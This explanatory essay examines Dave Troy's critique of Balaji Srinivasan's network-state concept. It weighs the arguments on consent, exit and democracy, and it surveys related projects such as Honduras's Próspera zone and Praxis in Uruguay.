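# Dave Troy's critique of the network state and the politics of exit

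## Dave Troy, Balaji Srinivasan and the idea of a network state

A network state is a proposed kind of country that begins as an online community. Balaji Srinivasan, an American entrepreneur and investor, set out the proposal in his 2022 book *The Network State*. People who share a conviction would find one another online, pool their money to buy property in many places, and eventually persuade existing governments to recognise them as a state. Srinivasan presents this as a peaceful way to try out new forms of government. Dave Troy, an American technology entrepreneur turned investigative journalist, regards it as a new version of an old libertarian wish to escape democratic government.

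Troy owns and edits America 2.0, a subscriber-funded publication whose stated aim is to advance democracy in the United States and elsewhere. He also runs Toad Social, a server on the Mastodon social network for people interested in journalism and democracy. He writes a monthly column, "The Wide Angle", for The Washington Spectator. His biography there mentions an interest in online extremism, a fellowship at the think tank New America, and work that has appeared at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. On his podcast, *Dave Troy Presents*, he has interviewed writers such as Lucy Ash, who discussed the Russian Orthodox Church and its ties to the Russian state.

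Troy tends to look for connections, often over long stretches of time. "Paranoia on Parade", his investigation published by the Spectator in June 2022, covers nearly a century of history behind the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021. That November, in a *Wide Angle* column, he treated the fall in cryptocurrency prices, Russia's surrender of Kherson, Elon Musk's troubles at Twitter and the Democrats' good midterm results as "a single networked phenomenon". The method suits a subject in which the same investors and writers keep appearing. It also carries a risk, since events can happen in the same month, or involve the same people, without one having caused another.

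### A country modelled on a startup

Much of Srinivasan's vocabulary comes from his career. The introduction to an interview on tim.blog (2021) lists him as a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a former general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a co-founder of several companies, including the genetic testing firm Counsyl. His book describes a new country growing like a startup, from a founder's pitch to diplomatic recognition, which takes the place of a stock exchange listing.

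Srinivasan gives a short and a long definition of a network state. In the short one, it is "a highly aligned online community" that can act collectively, crowdfunds territory in many countries and "eventually gains diplomatic recognition from pre-existing states". The long one has a dozen conditions, which he goes through one at a time in the chapter *On Network States*.

Srinivasan wants the members of a network state to form a social network with selective admission. An applicant might submit an essay, show a suitable career or put in time, but money alone should not be enough. Members are drawn together by a "moral innovation", a principle that they think good and the rest of the world thinks bad, or the reverse. Srinivasan also wants them to have a sense of nationhood, civil manners online and a habit of acting together. A recognised founder leads and may share power later, but Srinivasan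 is wary of doing so early, because "it's easy to give away power and hard to consolidate it". A member who dislikes the result can leave and found another society.

Government runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers so that no single one can secretly alter it. The society's own cryptocurrency system handles money, property registers, logins, and birth and marriage certificates. Each member signs a "social smart contract", a term that combines Rousseau's social contract with the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. Signing gives an administrator limited powers over the member's digital accounts and deposits in return for admission. Srinivasan describes how this might work in a building the society owns. If someone misbehaves, an online trial follows, and the administrator freezes the offender's deposit and temporarily shuts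 them out of every electronic lock. The police of the surrounding country handle physical crime until the society wins recognition.

Under the remaining conditions, the territory is an "archipelago" of homes, offices and shops in different countries, with a capital in virtual reality. It is scattered partly for defence, since a stronger power can invade a city but would need a campaign in many jurisdictions to seize a thousand apartments. The society also keeps an "on-chain census", a running count of population, income and property that outsiders can check, to convince sceptical governments that it is as big as its founder claims.

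The book illustrates the idea with a network state of 1.7 million people who have more than $157 billion in annual income and 136 million square metres of property. That is about $92,000 and 80 square metres per person, a high income but only enough space for a flat each, so others would have to provide the farms, roads and reservoirs. The population is not implausibly small for a state. Srinivasan points out that 20% of the 193 United Nations member states have fewer than a million people and 55% have fewer than ten million.

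The Network State describes seven steps to founding a network state. A founder starts an online group, or "startup society", then organises it into a "network union" that can act for its members, for instance by buying in bulk or bargaining with companies. Members begin to meet in person while they build an internal economy in cryptocurrency. Once they have enough trust and money, they buy apartments, houses, perhaps whole towns. They link these places online, conduct the census, and finally negotiate for recognition from at least one existing government.

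That last step was missing from Srinivasan's earlier definition. The one-sentence version in his 2021 essay, also titled *The Network State*, ended with "a plan to crowdfund territory". By 2022 he was telling fellow enthusiasts that libertarians underrate recognition, because without it a society cannot make law for its own land and any government may invade. However, he sets a rather low bar for a first success, since he says a city or province could be the first to recognise a new society. A city has no power under international law to recognise a state, so such recognition would bring publicity and perhaps some local favours, but not sovereignty.

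Srinivasan's best-known example is a society without sugar. In the chapter *The One Commandment*, he imagines a founder who begins with a history of American dietary advice, arguing that the government's grain-heavy "Food Pyramid" gave cover to the spread of sugar and the obesity epidemic. People who agree gather online. They crowdfund apartment buildings and gyms, and perhaps later small towns, and ban sugar and processed food at the border. Srinivasan calls this society "Keto Kosher". Rival societies of meat-eaters or followers of a "paleo" diet could set up nearby.

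Keto Kosher needs buildings but no recognition, because no country forbids its residents to avoid sugar. Srinivasan places it between two other hypothetical societies. One, a guild that protects members from online shaming, could exist entirely on the internet. The other, in which anyone may buy or sell any medical product, would need a government to suspend its drug laws, and he suggests Malta or an American governor willing to declare a "sanctuary state" for biomedicine. The sovereignty a society needs therefore depends on what its members want to do, and many of the communities he describes would never have to become states.

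### Zones, charter cities and seasteads

Three older ideas resemble the network state. A special economic zone is an area where a government lowers taxes or customs duties, or relaxes other business rules, to attract investment, but most national law still applies. A charter city differs more from the country around it because it has its own laws and administration. Troy treats the self-governing zones of Honduras and Praxis, a venture to build a new city, as part of the same movement as the network state. Seasteading means settling permanently in international waters, on ships or platforms. Patri Friedman conceived it and the investor Peter Thiel backed it, but Srinivasan noted in 2022 that nobody had yet done it at scale.

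In all three, the organisers start with a place and then look for residents. Srinivasan reverses the order, which he calls "cloud first, land last". The ideas can still overlap. He suggests that a startup society with tens of thousands of members might one day crowdfund a cruise ship. A society that wanted its own drug laws would have to negotiate much the same deal with a host government as charter city promoters do.

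### The argument from consent

Most people never choose their citizenship, and when they lose an election, they live under rules they voted against. In a network state, every founding member would have read and signed the terms. Srinivasan compares this to a job at Ford. The chief executive may run the company from the top down, or the workers may own it as a cooperative. He argues that either arrangement is ethical as long as employees agreed to it and can quit. He concludes that "given the consent of the governed, any form of government is internally legitimate."

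Srinivasan compares his proposed societies with majority rule twice in the same chapter. In the first passage, he says a community could settle its moral consensus through a "51% democracy", where "51% of people can outvote the other 49%", or a "100% democracy", where all the people "have migrated into a system and can migrate out at any time". He adds that there are many other techniques and that the choice among them matters less than the consent. The second passage, addressed to political progressives, is more combative. He writes that these societies are "far more democratic" than existing governments because every member has chosen to be there, "rather than 51% imposing their will on a reluctant 49%", and he calls network states "models for 100% democracy, not merely 51% democracy".

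Consent also makes it possible to experiment. Volunteers can move to a place with a new drug law and others can copy what works, whereas nobody can try out the law on a third of a country. Srinivasan thinks large changes have happened this way before. In his account, the Soviet system fell because the United States offered a working alternative, and Deng Xiaoping turned to capitalism because Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan had prospered under it. Those alternatives had armies and cost a great deal to defend. A network state would grow "not by conquest or coercion, but through volition and innovation". It would recruit members and buy land from willing sellers, and it would shrink if people stopped wanting to live in it.

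This picture is attractive, and experiments like Keto Kosher would harm no one. A few might turn up something useful, though the results would be less informative than Srinivasan hopes, since people who move house to avoid sugar are likely to be healthier than average before they arrive.

The 100% measures only the share of members who chose to join, and it would stay at 100% even if the founder then made every decision alone. The 51% describes a way for members who disagree to make decisions after they have joined. A society can have both, as Srinivasan allows, so the two figures don't really conflict. He also expects network states to grow through births as well as recruitment, and mentions citizenship by descent as one possible rule. Under that rule, a child would become a citizen without signing anything, just as a child born in Ohio does.

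Srinivasan concedes that the Ford argument works only where people can do without Ford. With a company as hard to avoid as Google, he says, "you might want some kind of say" in how it is run. Most existing states are also hard to avoid, and a network state that held its members' homes, savings and records might become so.

In his review *Balaji-land*, the economist Arnold Kling likes the idea of testing moral innovations on volunteers but raises a practical objection. He asks what happens when a homeowner in Silver Spring, Maryland, joins a network state. The county will still tax him, and the neighbours will still expect him to obey the zoning rules. Kling argues that unless each government agrees to release its residents, the network state is only a club with extra rules. Srinivasan partly concedes this, since he leaves law enforcement to the host country until the network state is recognised.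 His account of why a government would agree is weaker. He notes that small countries such as El Salvador and Tuvalu have already made deals with startups, which is some evidence that governments will bargain, but not that they will give up territory or taxes.

### Exit and voice

The consent argument rests entirely on the freedom to leave, and Srinivasan takes his account of leaving from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, as when a customer changes brands or a citizen emigrates. Or they can stay and try to change things by complaining, protesting or voting, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps some people from leaving at once, so voice has time to work.

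Srinivasan built a 2013 talk on this pair of ideas at Startup School, an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator. As Reason reported in *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control*, he told the audience that "exit amplifies voice", because officials listen harder "when people are leaving in droves". He concluded that democracies should make leaving easier. He had in mind mainly tools such as Bitcoin and 3D printing, which would let people avoid bad policies without moving, rather than new countries. Critics took the talk as a call for secession, which he denied. Hazlitt's *The Virtual Expatriates and Exurbanites of Silicon Valley* quotes him as saying that he was a registered Democrat, not a libertarian, and that the talk was about emigration.

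Hirschman was less sure that exit and voice help each other. He had seen Nigeria's railways lose customers to lorries and fail to improve, because the customers most likely to complain had left and public money covered the losses. Easy exit can remove the people who would have fought to repair an institution. Whether exit strengthens or weakens voice varies from case to case, and Srinivasan's slogan covers only the first possibility.

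It is also unclear how freely members could leave a network state. In *We need network societies, not network states*, Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter call the right to leave "asymmetric" because Srinivasan insists on it against existing countries, yet gives the founder and engineers of a new one "root access", the master control of a computer system, over members' digital affairs. (Slaughter heads New America, where Troy has been a fellow.) Srinivasan does write in *The Network State* that every legitimate state will need this power, and he offers two checks on it, the right to leave and the private keys, or secret codes, with which members control their own assets. Those checks would protect a person's Bitcoin well enough, but they would give less protection to someone whose money is in a deposit that the administrator can freeze, or in a share of an apartment building that only other members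 want to buy.

Siddarth and colleagues also estimate, without giving a calculation, that at most 1% of the world's population would be both willing and rich enough to join. They mean this as a sign that the idea has little appeal. But 1% is about 80 million people, enough to fill more than forty network states of the size in Srinivasan's illustration. If these people were as well off as the members he imagines, the countries they left would lose a noticeable amount of tax revenue.

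## Why Troy calls the network state anti-democratic

Srinivasan expects a network state to be more democratic than an existing country, because everyone in it would have chosen to join. Troy argues the opposite in *Decoding the "Network State"*, an America 2.0 article. He gives no date, but he refers to Daniel Lurie as San Francisco's mayor-elect and to the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, so he must have written it between early December 2024 and early January 2025. His argument has four premises:

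1. The network state treats government as a business and citizens as its customers.
2. The idea descends from the economist Milton Friedman, from the seasteading of his grandson Patri Friedman, and from the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin.
3. A society that people opt into is a "country club democracy", which is not rule by the whole people.
4. The worldview behind the idea helps hostile powers.

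Troy concludes that Americans should watch network states and charter cities closely and "give them no quarter". He says a main reason to oppose the idea is that it helps hostile powers, but that is a separate charge from being anti-democratic. Russia might get no use out of a private town with a dictatorial owner and a lot out of a movement with scrupulous internal elections. Whether the network state is anti-democratic depends mostly on the claim about country clubs.

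### Government as a business

According to Troy, proponents of the network state ask why people whose government serves them badly can't take their "business" elsewhere, as customers can. He traces this idea to Milton Friedman's *Free to Choose* (1980), a bestselling book and public television series that argued for markets and competition in areas such as schooling, welfare and housing. In Troy's view, the network state extends the principle to everything a government does.

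Srinivasan's 2021 essay *The Network State* supports this charge better than anything Troy quotes. In it, Srinivasan says a founder could sell a network state to another one, much as Instagram's founders sold their company to Facebook. The citizens' logins would move to the buyer's system, and the smart locks on their doors would get a software update. He mentions no vote on the sale, but people who disliked the new owner could leave for any other network state that would admit them.

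By 2022 Srinivasan was putting more emphasis on belonging. In The Network State, he argues that "missionary societies outcompete mercenary ones", and cites the historian Paul Johnson's remark that America's religious colonies survived winters that the for-profit ones did not. So "customer" describes a member's power over the owner fairly well, but it leaves out the shared creed. This makes the network state look better than it is, since a shop does not usually care what its customers believe.

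### From Milton Friedman to Yarvin

Troy attended the first Network State conference, which Srinivasan held near Amsterdam on 30 October 2023. In his announcement, *Network State Conference 2023* (2023), Srinivasan invited people who were building a "parallel establishment" of new media, schools, money and cities. Tickets cost $99, and he reported more than a thousand attendees. Troy found the event "overwhelmingly male" and photographed Patri Friedman entertaining a circle of admirers. He writes that most of the talks were about co-living, meetups and housing technology, much of which the web industry had already tried in the late 2000s.

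A second eyewitness report, the Institute of Network Cultures' *The Network State conference @Taets, Zaandam* (2023), also notes how few women there were and describes a long series of business pitches without any discussion. Speakers talked about "the city as a start-up" and about a "sovereignty stack", meaning a person's strategic choice of passports and company addresses. The report independently supports Troy's view that the movement treats government as a service to shop for.

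Srinivasan's debt to Patri Friedman is well documented. His 2021 essay credits Friedman with a seasteading term for movable territory, and Friedman spoke at the conference for Pronomos, his charter city fund. The link to Patri's grandfather, Milton Friedman, is looser. Milton did prefer exit to voice in at least one famous case. He proposed school vouchers so that parents could change schools instead of relying on "cumbrous political channels", a phrase Hirschman quoted in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* as an example of an economist's bias. But taxpayers would have funded the vouchers and elected legislatures would have passed them. Troy adds that Milton's followers had tried similar policies under the Pinochet dictatorship in Chile. This shows that free markets can exist without elections, but not that people who favour markets want to abolish elections.

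Troy's main evidence about Yarvin is Urbit, a computing platform Yarvin created to give users control over their own data and identities. Troy suggests it might one day produce a network of people who live under different law. This is rather speculative, although the conference took place right after Urbit's own gathering, and some people probably went to both. Patchwork, Yarvin's 2008 proposal to replace nations with thousands of small states, is a closer precedent, but Troy does not discuss it in the article. A joint-stock company would run each state without regard to the residents' opinions, and anyone unhappy could move. Srinivasan comes close to this when he describes the network state as "a polity that prizes exit above voice", but unlike Yarvin, he would let members set up elections if they want them.

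Siddarth and colleagues also say that Srinivasan allies himself with the neoreactionaries, Yarvin's school of thought, but they name *The Sovereign Individual* as the inspiration for his book. James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted in that 1997 book that digital money would free talented people from taxes and nation states. *The Sovereign Individual* also features prominently in Troy's *Paranoia on Parade* (2022), where he reports that it shaped Peter Thiel's plans for the payments company PayPal.

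All this makes a good case that the network state is less new than it looks. It cannot show whether the idea is undemocratic, because people can borrow ideas from someone who opposed elections and still hold elections themselves.

### "Country club democracy"

Troy applies this phrase to decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members usually vote with crypto tokens under rules written in software. He writes that anyone sufficiently "in the know" can join the experiment, but that this is not rule by the *demos*, the whole people. His connection between DAOs and network states is justified, because Srinivasan described a network state in a 2021 essay as "a DAO that materializes in patches of earth". Srinivasan also wrote that people would usually gain an additional citizenship by holding enough of the state's coin and meeting other requirements, such as civility.

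In an invented example, a DAO called Harbour has 1,000 members and owns several apartment buildings. Ten early investors hold 60% of the votes, 6% each, and the other 990 members share the remaining 40% equally. Each investor has about 150 times as many votes as an ordinary member. If the ten agree, they win by 60 to 40 even when all 990 oppose them. If all ten vote but only a tenth of the ordinary members do, six investors can outvote everyone else by 36 to 28.

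Ana, one of the 990, has put her savings of $40,000 into a share of her flat. The ten investors vote to double the monthly fees, which she cannot afford. She can campaign against the increase, but the result would stand even if she won over every ordinary member. To leave, she must first sell her share, and only members may buy it. They face the same higher fees, so her best offer is $25,000. Leaving would cost her $15,000 plus moving expenses. Her best remaining hope is a court in the host country, which might protect her as a tenant or a shareholder. If Harbour became a recognised state with its own courts, she could lose that protection too.

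Better rules would help. If Harbour required a two-thirds majority, the ten investors would need the votes of about 165 other members, although six of the ten could block any reform. Giving each member one vote would remove the imbalance altogether. Siddarth and colleagues, who are severe critics of Srinivasan, think well of DAOs that have experimented with matching grants for public goods and with delegated voting. Harbour's faults come from concentrated votes and an expensive exit, and a society that people opt into need not have either.

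Srinivasan would reply that Ana read the rules, signed them and is free to leave. A writer for Reason magazine found his vision "profoundly democratic and consensual" on similar grounds. This is a fair answer to an investor with a second home, but a much weaker one to Ana, who cannot afford to leave.

Troy would still object if members had equal votes, because many people affected by a society's decisions would never have joined it. Children are the clearest example. A democracy gives them a vote when they grow up, whatever they believe, but a society with selective admission might reject a child who came to doubt its founding principle. Siddarth and colleagues interpret Srinivasan as accepting that families may be separated this way, and as believing that relatives who disagree about politics probably wouldn't want to share a state.

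A network state's neighbours would have no vote in it, even if it changed their rents. At the Amsterdam conference, speakers presented projects in places such as Roatán in Honduras, Norman's Cay in the Bahamas and Palau. The Institute of Network Cultures writer predicted that land purchases and rising prices would push local people out. That is a forecast, and new residents might also bring jobs. The network state's workers might not have a vote either. In *The Tech Barons have a blueprint drawn in crayon*, a review of Srinivasan's book, the American scholar of political communication Dave Karpf asks who would clean the houses and deliver the packages, and whether "those people have rights".

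Every democracy excludes some people, as France does when it bars Belgians from voting in its national elections. Troy never says exactly which exclusions he considers anti-democratic, but his comparison of the network state to a country club suggests an answer. A club may choose its members because people remain citizens of a state that gives them courts, schools and a vote whether or not the club accepts them. A democratic state has to keep citizens it would rather not have, including those who are poor or ill and those who reject its founding principles. On this reading, a country club threatens democracy when it takes over the powers of a state and still chooses its members.

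Troy goes further and says that these ideas "tend more towards fascism". That is much harder to defend, because a country club does not conscript anyone or ban its rivals. He gives a partial reason in *Paranoia on Parade*, where he says it is "fundamentally a fascist idea" that money should be private and out of officials' hands. But Mussolini's government gave the Bank of Italy the sole right to issue banknotes in 1926 and imposed exchange controls in 1934.

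### Gold, the dollar and Project Russia

Troy's claim about hostile powers starts from an old American dispute over money. Until 1933, anyone could exchange dollars for gold at $20.67 an ounce, which limited how many dollars the government could create. That year Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in their gold and took the country off the gold standard to pay for his New Deal programmes. In 1971 Richard Nixon ended the remaining link between gold and the dollar. Since then the dollar has been fiat money, meaning that no commodity backs it.

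According to Troy, wealthy industrialists had valued gold because it helped them control government spending. He traces their grievance from the American Liberty League of the 1930s through the anti-communist John Birch Society to Ron Paul's 2008 presidential campaign, and then to Bitcoin, which has a fixed limit of 21 million coins. Some of the later links are well documented. Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, said in 2019 that the company's first mission was a global currency independent of "corrupt cartels of banks and governments".

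Srinivasan's predictions fit this history. Karpf reports that Srinivasan's book predicts a second American civil war, which begins when a bankrupt government tries to seize people's Bitcoin. This would repeat Roosevelt's gold order, with Bitcoin in place of gold. In March 2023, Srinivasan bet a million dollars that hyperinflation was about to drive Bitcoin to $1 million, and lost.

Troy thinks two talks at the Amsterdam conference were the most revealing. Kathleen Tyson, a former central banker, proposed going "back to gold as the basis of international monetary discipline". Peter St Onge, representing the conservative Heritage Foundation, predicted that the current system would collapse. He called a gold-backed currency from the BRICS, a group of countries that includes Russia and China, "genuinely superior to the dollar". These were only two of the 39 talks on the official programme (The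 Network State, 2023), but they were consistent with Srinivasan's own bet.

Troy compares the ideas of the speakers in Amsterdam with *Project Russia*, a series of books that first circulated among Russian officials between 2005 and 2010. As Troy describes them in his *Wide Angle* column, the books condemn democracy as decadent and look forward to a "controlled global collapse", including that of the dollar, followed by a supranational state under a "Prince-Monk". Eksmo, one of Russia's largest publishers, published them anonymously, and Russian bloggers later attributed them mainly to Yuri Shalyganov. Troy says it is widely believed that the Kremlin commissioned the series, but that is weaker than evidence that it did. He also stresses that the books are almost unknown in the West, and they have no English translation, according to the page for RUSI's podcast *Could Project Russia Destroy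 the West?*, on which he was a guest. It is therefore unlikely that the speakers got their ideas from the books.

Troy makes a worse comparison when he writes that the two speakers' ideas are "straight out of" the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that first appeared in Russia in 1903 and purports to record a Jewish plot to rule the world. *Paranoia on Parade* does show that several American campaigners against the New Deal were antisemites who used such material. But neither of the remarks Troy quotes from Amsterdam mentions Jews or a plot. What the forgery says about gold even counts against the comparison, since its supposed plotters say that the gold standard has ruined the states that adopted it.

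People with similar ideas may not want the same outcome, and even if they do, they may not be working together. Troy has good evidence of similar ideas. Srinivasan, the two speakers and *Project Russia* all predict that the dollar will fail.

Their aims differ much more. *Project Russia* ends with one ruler and one religion, whereas Srinivasan wants thousands of small societies. In his conference announcement, Srinivasan lists "capitulate to our new Chinese overlords" among the responses to Western decline that he rejects. St Onge told Kitco News, in *Is a civilizational crisis inevitable?* (2023), that losing the dollar's international role would be "absolutely catastrophic" for the United States, which suggests he does not hope for it. Tyson took her message to a different audience when she discussed the end of dollar dominance with the left-wing economist Michael Hudson in his *BRICS Doesn't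 Need a New Bancor* (2026). Troy could count that as confirmation too, because he has long warned of an alliance between the far left and the far right. But if agreement within one camp and agreement between opposing camps both support his theory, it is hard to see what would count against it.

Troy's strongest claim is that there is coordination. In *The Home Front with Reed Galen* (2025), an interview with a co-founder of the anti-Trump Lincoln Project, he said that Russia, China and American conservatives share a grievance about fiat currency, "have found each other, and are working towards a common goal". He can point to real contacts. American religious conservatives built an organisation with Russian counterparts after 1995, though no founders of network states were involved. Srinivasan and Tyson also know each other. At the start of The Network State Podcast's *After the US Dollar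 with Luke Gromen*, a speaker mentions meeting her and others from a shared group chat, but that contact involved no foreign government.

Troy makes the boldest version of his argument in his column on *Project Russia*. He writes that Elon Musk "appears to be Putin's point person in the United States", and notes that Musk had mentioned American bankruptcy at least 25 times since March 2024. But many people with no connection to Moscow worry publicly about the national debt. Troy also predicted in the column that tariffs, mass dismissals of federal workers and perhaps a debt default would follow Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. He was right about the tariffs and dismissals, but there was no default. Trump had campaigned on tariffs and on cutting the bureaucracy, so the forecast does little to show that the plan was Russian rather than American.

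Troy could make a more modest case without claiming any coordination. American sanctions work partly because foreign banks need dollars, so Russia would gain if much of the world's trade moved to gold or cryptocurrency, whatever the promoters of that change intended. Troy would then have to show that network states had helped cause the change, and he has not done so.

Troy also makes his conclusion conditional. If the world is in an absolute conflict with one winner and one loser, he writes, the network state is on the wrong side. He attributes the plan to split the world in two to *Project Russia*, and elsewhere he advises against thinking in terms of two opposing sides. He told Galen that Democrats wrongly imagine all Republicans as one "cabal" and should study the divisions among them instead. The same advice would apply to a conference whose programme included both a Heritage economist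 and people selling car-free neighbourhoods.

### Why an impractical idea could still do harm

Karpf doubts that there is much of a design. He describes Srinivasan's book as "a blueprint drawn in crayon" and complains that Srinivasan confuses club membership with citizenship. The book never explains who would pay for the fire brigade, the schools or the electricity grid in a building that had joined a network state. Karpf considered whether Srinivasan was hiding a plan that the public would hate, but concluded that Srinivasan hadn't noticed the problem.

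Karpf still considers the book a serious threat, because very rich people have taken it seriously. He explains the threat by money and ignorance alone, whereas Troy adds a foreign beneficiary. But Karpf goes too far when he calls the book a blueprint for the "government takeover" under Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE. Srinivasan's seven steps are about leaving a government, and none involves dismissing its staff. The book may reflect how some of these men think about the state without having guided their actions.

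Troy agrees that the idea is impractical. In America 2.0, he calls it a "warmed over recapitulation" of older ideas and says it has little popular appeal. It worries him because of who supports it. He writes that Thiel, Musk, J.D. Vance, Srinivasan and Vivek Ramaswamy had bought "outsized influence" in the incoming Trump administration. In the interview with Galen, he estimates that the crypto industry spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections and Musk another $250 million, against about $120 million from oil companies. He combines the first two figures to get nearly four times the oil money. The crypto industry's $200 million is still a lot for a cause with few voters, but without Musk, whose interests extend well beyond crypto, the ratio is less than two to one.

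Another of Troy's reasons is historical. The American Liberty League closed in 1940 for lack of public interest, and Barry Goldwater, whom the John Birch Society supported, lost the 1964 presidential election in a landslide. Their ideas survived both defeats. Troy told Galen that worldviews "always attract" new followers in the next generation, and that today's followers have an advantage because they offer young engineers an exciting future while their opponents defend a status quo with obvious flaws. He ended *Paranoia on Parade* by warning that "even bad ideas likely to end in disaster still have their appeal", and that people can do great harm while pursuing them.

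## The projects Troy groups together, from Honduras to Greenland

Troy argues that the movement has already changed real places. In America 2.0, he lists the self-governing zones of Honduras, freeports in England, El Salvador under President Nayib Bukele, and NEOM, a giant development in the Saudi desert. He also includes California Forever, a proposed city northeast of San Francisco, and the "Freedom Cities" that Donald Trump promised in his 2024 campaign. Troy attributes all six to the impulse he sees behind the network state, a belief that "if privatization is good for some things, it's necessarily good for everything".

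The six differ a great deal in who governs them, who agreed to them, and whether residents can vote.

| Project | Who governs | Who agreed to it | Residents' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduran ZEDEs | Private promoters, under a committee the president appointed | Congress, after removing four judges | National elections, and limited say inside the zone |
| English freeports | Councils, port operators and central government | Elected governments | Unchanged |
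| El Salvador | President Bukele | Voters, despite a constitutional ban on his re-election | Yes, with few remaining checks on the winner |
| NEOM | A state-owned company | The Saudi monarchy | No national elections |
| California Forever | Existing local and state authorities | Landowners who sold; officials must approve building | Unchanged |
| Freedom Cities | Undecided | Congress would have to legislate | Federal elections; local votes would depend on the charter |

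The English freeports and NEOM fit Troy's description worst. A freeport is an area around a port where firms pay less tax and customs duty, but English courts, police and employment law still apply. NEOM belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Its defenders say the country needs industries other than oil. The authorities evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe to make room for it, which is a serious objection to an absolute monarchy rather than to privatisation.

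Bukele is closer to Troy's subject, since he made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021. But he has enlarged the state's power, jailing tens of thousands of people under emergency rules. His supporters point to a steep fall in murders and his landslide re-election in 2024. He could run only because judges chosen by his allies set aside the ban on consecutive terms. Troy calls him a dictator, which is defensible, but Bukele took over an existing state rather than replacing it with a company.

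California Forever is mostly a property development. Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 9/4/23* (2023) describes how a company led by Jan Sramek bought $800 million of farmland in Solano County, with backers including the investor Marc Andreessen and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman. The company bought quietly so that sellers would not raise their prices, which was hard on people who sold early. Residents of the planned city would still live under Californian law and vote in Californian elections, so investing in the project does not imply wanting a new country. Supporters argue that the region badly needs homes. In 2024 the company proposed a ballot measure that would have let it build, but withdrew it before the vote.

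### Próspera and the Honduran zones

The Honduran zones match Troy's description much better. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article very hostile to them, traces their history to 2011, when Congress amended the constitution to allow charter cities of the kind the American economist Paul Romer had proposed. Romer withdrew the following year, complaining that the government had kept him out of its decisions. Opponents filed more than fifty legal challenges, and in October 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law.

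Two months later, Congress dismissed the four constitutional judges who had opposed the law. In January 2013 it amended the constitution again to create the ZEDEs, and it passed a detailed law later that year. Each zone could have its own taxes, customs, courts, labour rules and police. A committee appointed by the executive supervised the zones.

The first zone, Próspera, opened on the Caribbean island of Roatán almost seven years later. Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-American financier, founded it, and its backers include venture funds associated with Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Próspera's promoter appoints four of the nine council members, and the other five are elected. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the elected members cannot pass one alone.

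Próspera's supporters say it bought its land from willing sellers and that residents sign an agreement before they join. They also say it brings jobs to a country that many people leave to find work, and that investors would not come without a long guarantee against changes in the law. Honduras had a coup in 2009, so investors' fear of such changes is reasonable. But people in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock had not signed any agreement, and they worried that the state would seize their land for the zone. The ZEDE law allowed this, although Próspera promised not to accept land taken that way.

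Honduran voters eventually got a say in 2021, when they elected Xiomara Castro president after she promised to abolish the zones. Congress unanimously repealed the law in April 2022. That December, Próspera's investors claimed about $10.7 billion from Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. The claim equalled about a third of the country's annual output. It was far more than the investors had spent because it included profits they expected to make over decades. In September 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the zones were unconstitutional.

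In June 2026, Próspera was still consolidating its hold on territory in Roatán and pressing on with the arbitration, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). By then Honduras had a new president, Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones. His government has tried to reassure foreign investors, and it rejoined ICSID on 16 August 2026 after almost two years outside. The head of the central bank defended the return as a way to have "clear rules", according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). The return matters more to future investors than to Próspera, which filed its claim before Honduras left.

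The government had not restored the zones by late September, when Cruz (2026) wrote in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* that they "remain legally void". A month later, Tercera Información described a renewed push to bring them back and protests against it.

Próspera is Troy's best example because its legal guarantee was meant to outlast elections. Voters could still abolish the zones, but they might have to pay an enormous sum to do so. The investors reply, fairly, that a government that invites people to build under one law should compensate them if it cancels that law. Mining companies make the same argument under the same treaties. It is a good argument for repaying what Próspera spent, but a weaker one for paying decades of expected profit, because Congress could pass the zone's law only after removing the judges who objected.

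### Praxis in Uruguay

Praxis is closer than Próspera to Srinivasan's idea, because it recruited members online before it had any land. The Fence's *Praxis Makes Perfect* describes an early plan for a city of 10,000 people, probably in Europe. Once enough people had agreed to move, Praxis would persuade a country to let them build. Dryden Brown, its chief executive and co-founder, was still looking for a place around the Mediterranean when a reporter met him in Montenegro, according to an article that PM Press (2024) reprinted.

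In September 2026, Brown announced that he had found a site in Uruguay. Praxis would start inside +Colonia, a development along eight kilometres of coast near Colonia del Sacramento, about an hour by ferry from Buenos Aires. +Colonia's founder, Eduardo Bastitta, is an Argentine businessman who advises President Javier Milei.

The announced sums are much larger than the money Praxis is known to have received. It had raised almost $20 million by 2023, partly from Altman's fund Apollo Projects, according to Il Post's *Il progetto per costruire una città futuristica per ricchi stranieri in Uruguay* (2026). In 2024 a cryptocurrency firm, GEM Digital, offered a $500 million credit line that Praxis may draw on. Praxis then announced about $1 billion of investment in Uruguay. Pérez (2026), in *“Nación” de personas con “estándares de belleza europeo-occidentales”*, reports that this figure is a projection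 and that nobody has committed the money. Pérez also reports that Thiel declined to invest directly because he doubted Praxis could carry out the project.

The membership figures are just as uncertain. The Californian journalist Gil Duran, who writes about the network state on his site The Nerd Reich, reported in *Praxis* that the company's website claimed 13,718 members. By September 2026, *Comunidad tecnológica ligada al creador de ChatGPT anunció desembarco en Uruguay* (Mesa, 2026) described a digital community of about 150,000. According to Praxis, 4,500 people have said they would move. Bastitta expects members to rent 150 homes in 2027, or one for every thousand people in the community. Praxis has until the end of that year to start buying land in +Colonia.

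Praxis calls itself "the first Neostate" and says it is building "toward an autonomous nation". Duran reports that an earlier manifesto predicted that nation states would fall and a privately owned country would become the next superpower. Troy warns about much the same future. Brown says he is neither a Democrat nor a progressive, but objects to being called right-wing. He presents Praxis as a home for founders and artists, and as the birthplace of a new culture inspired by Greece, Rome and the Renaissance.

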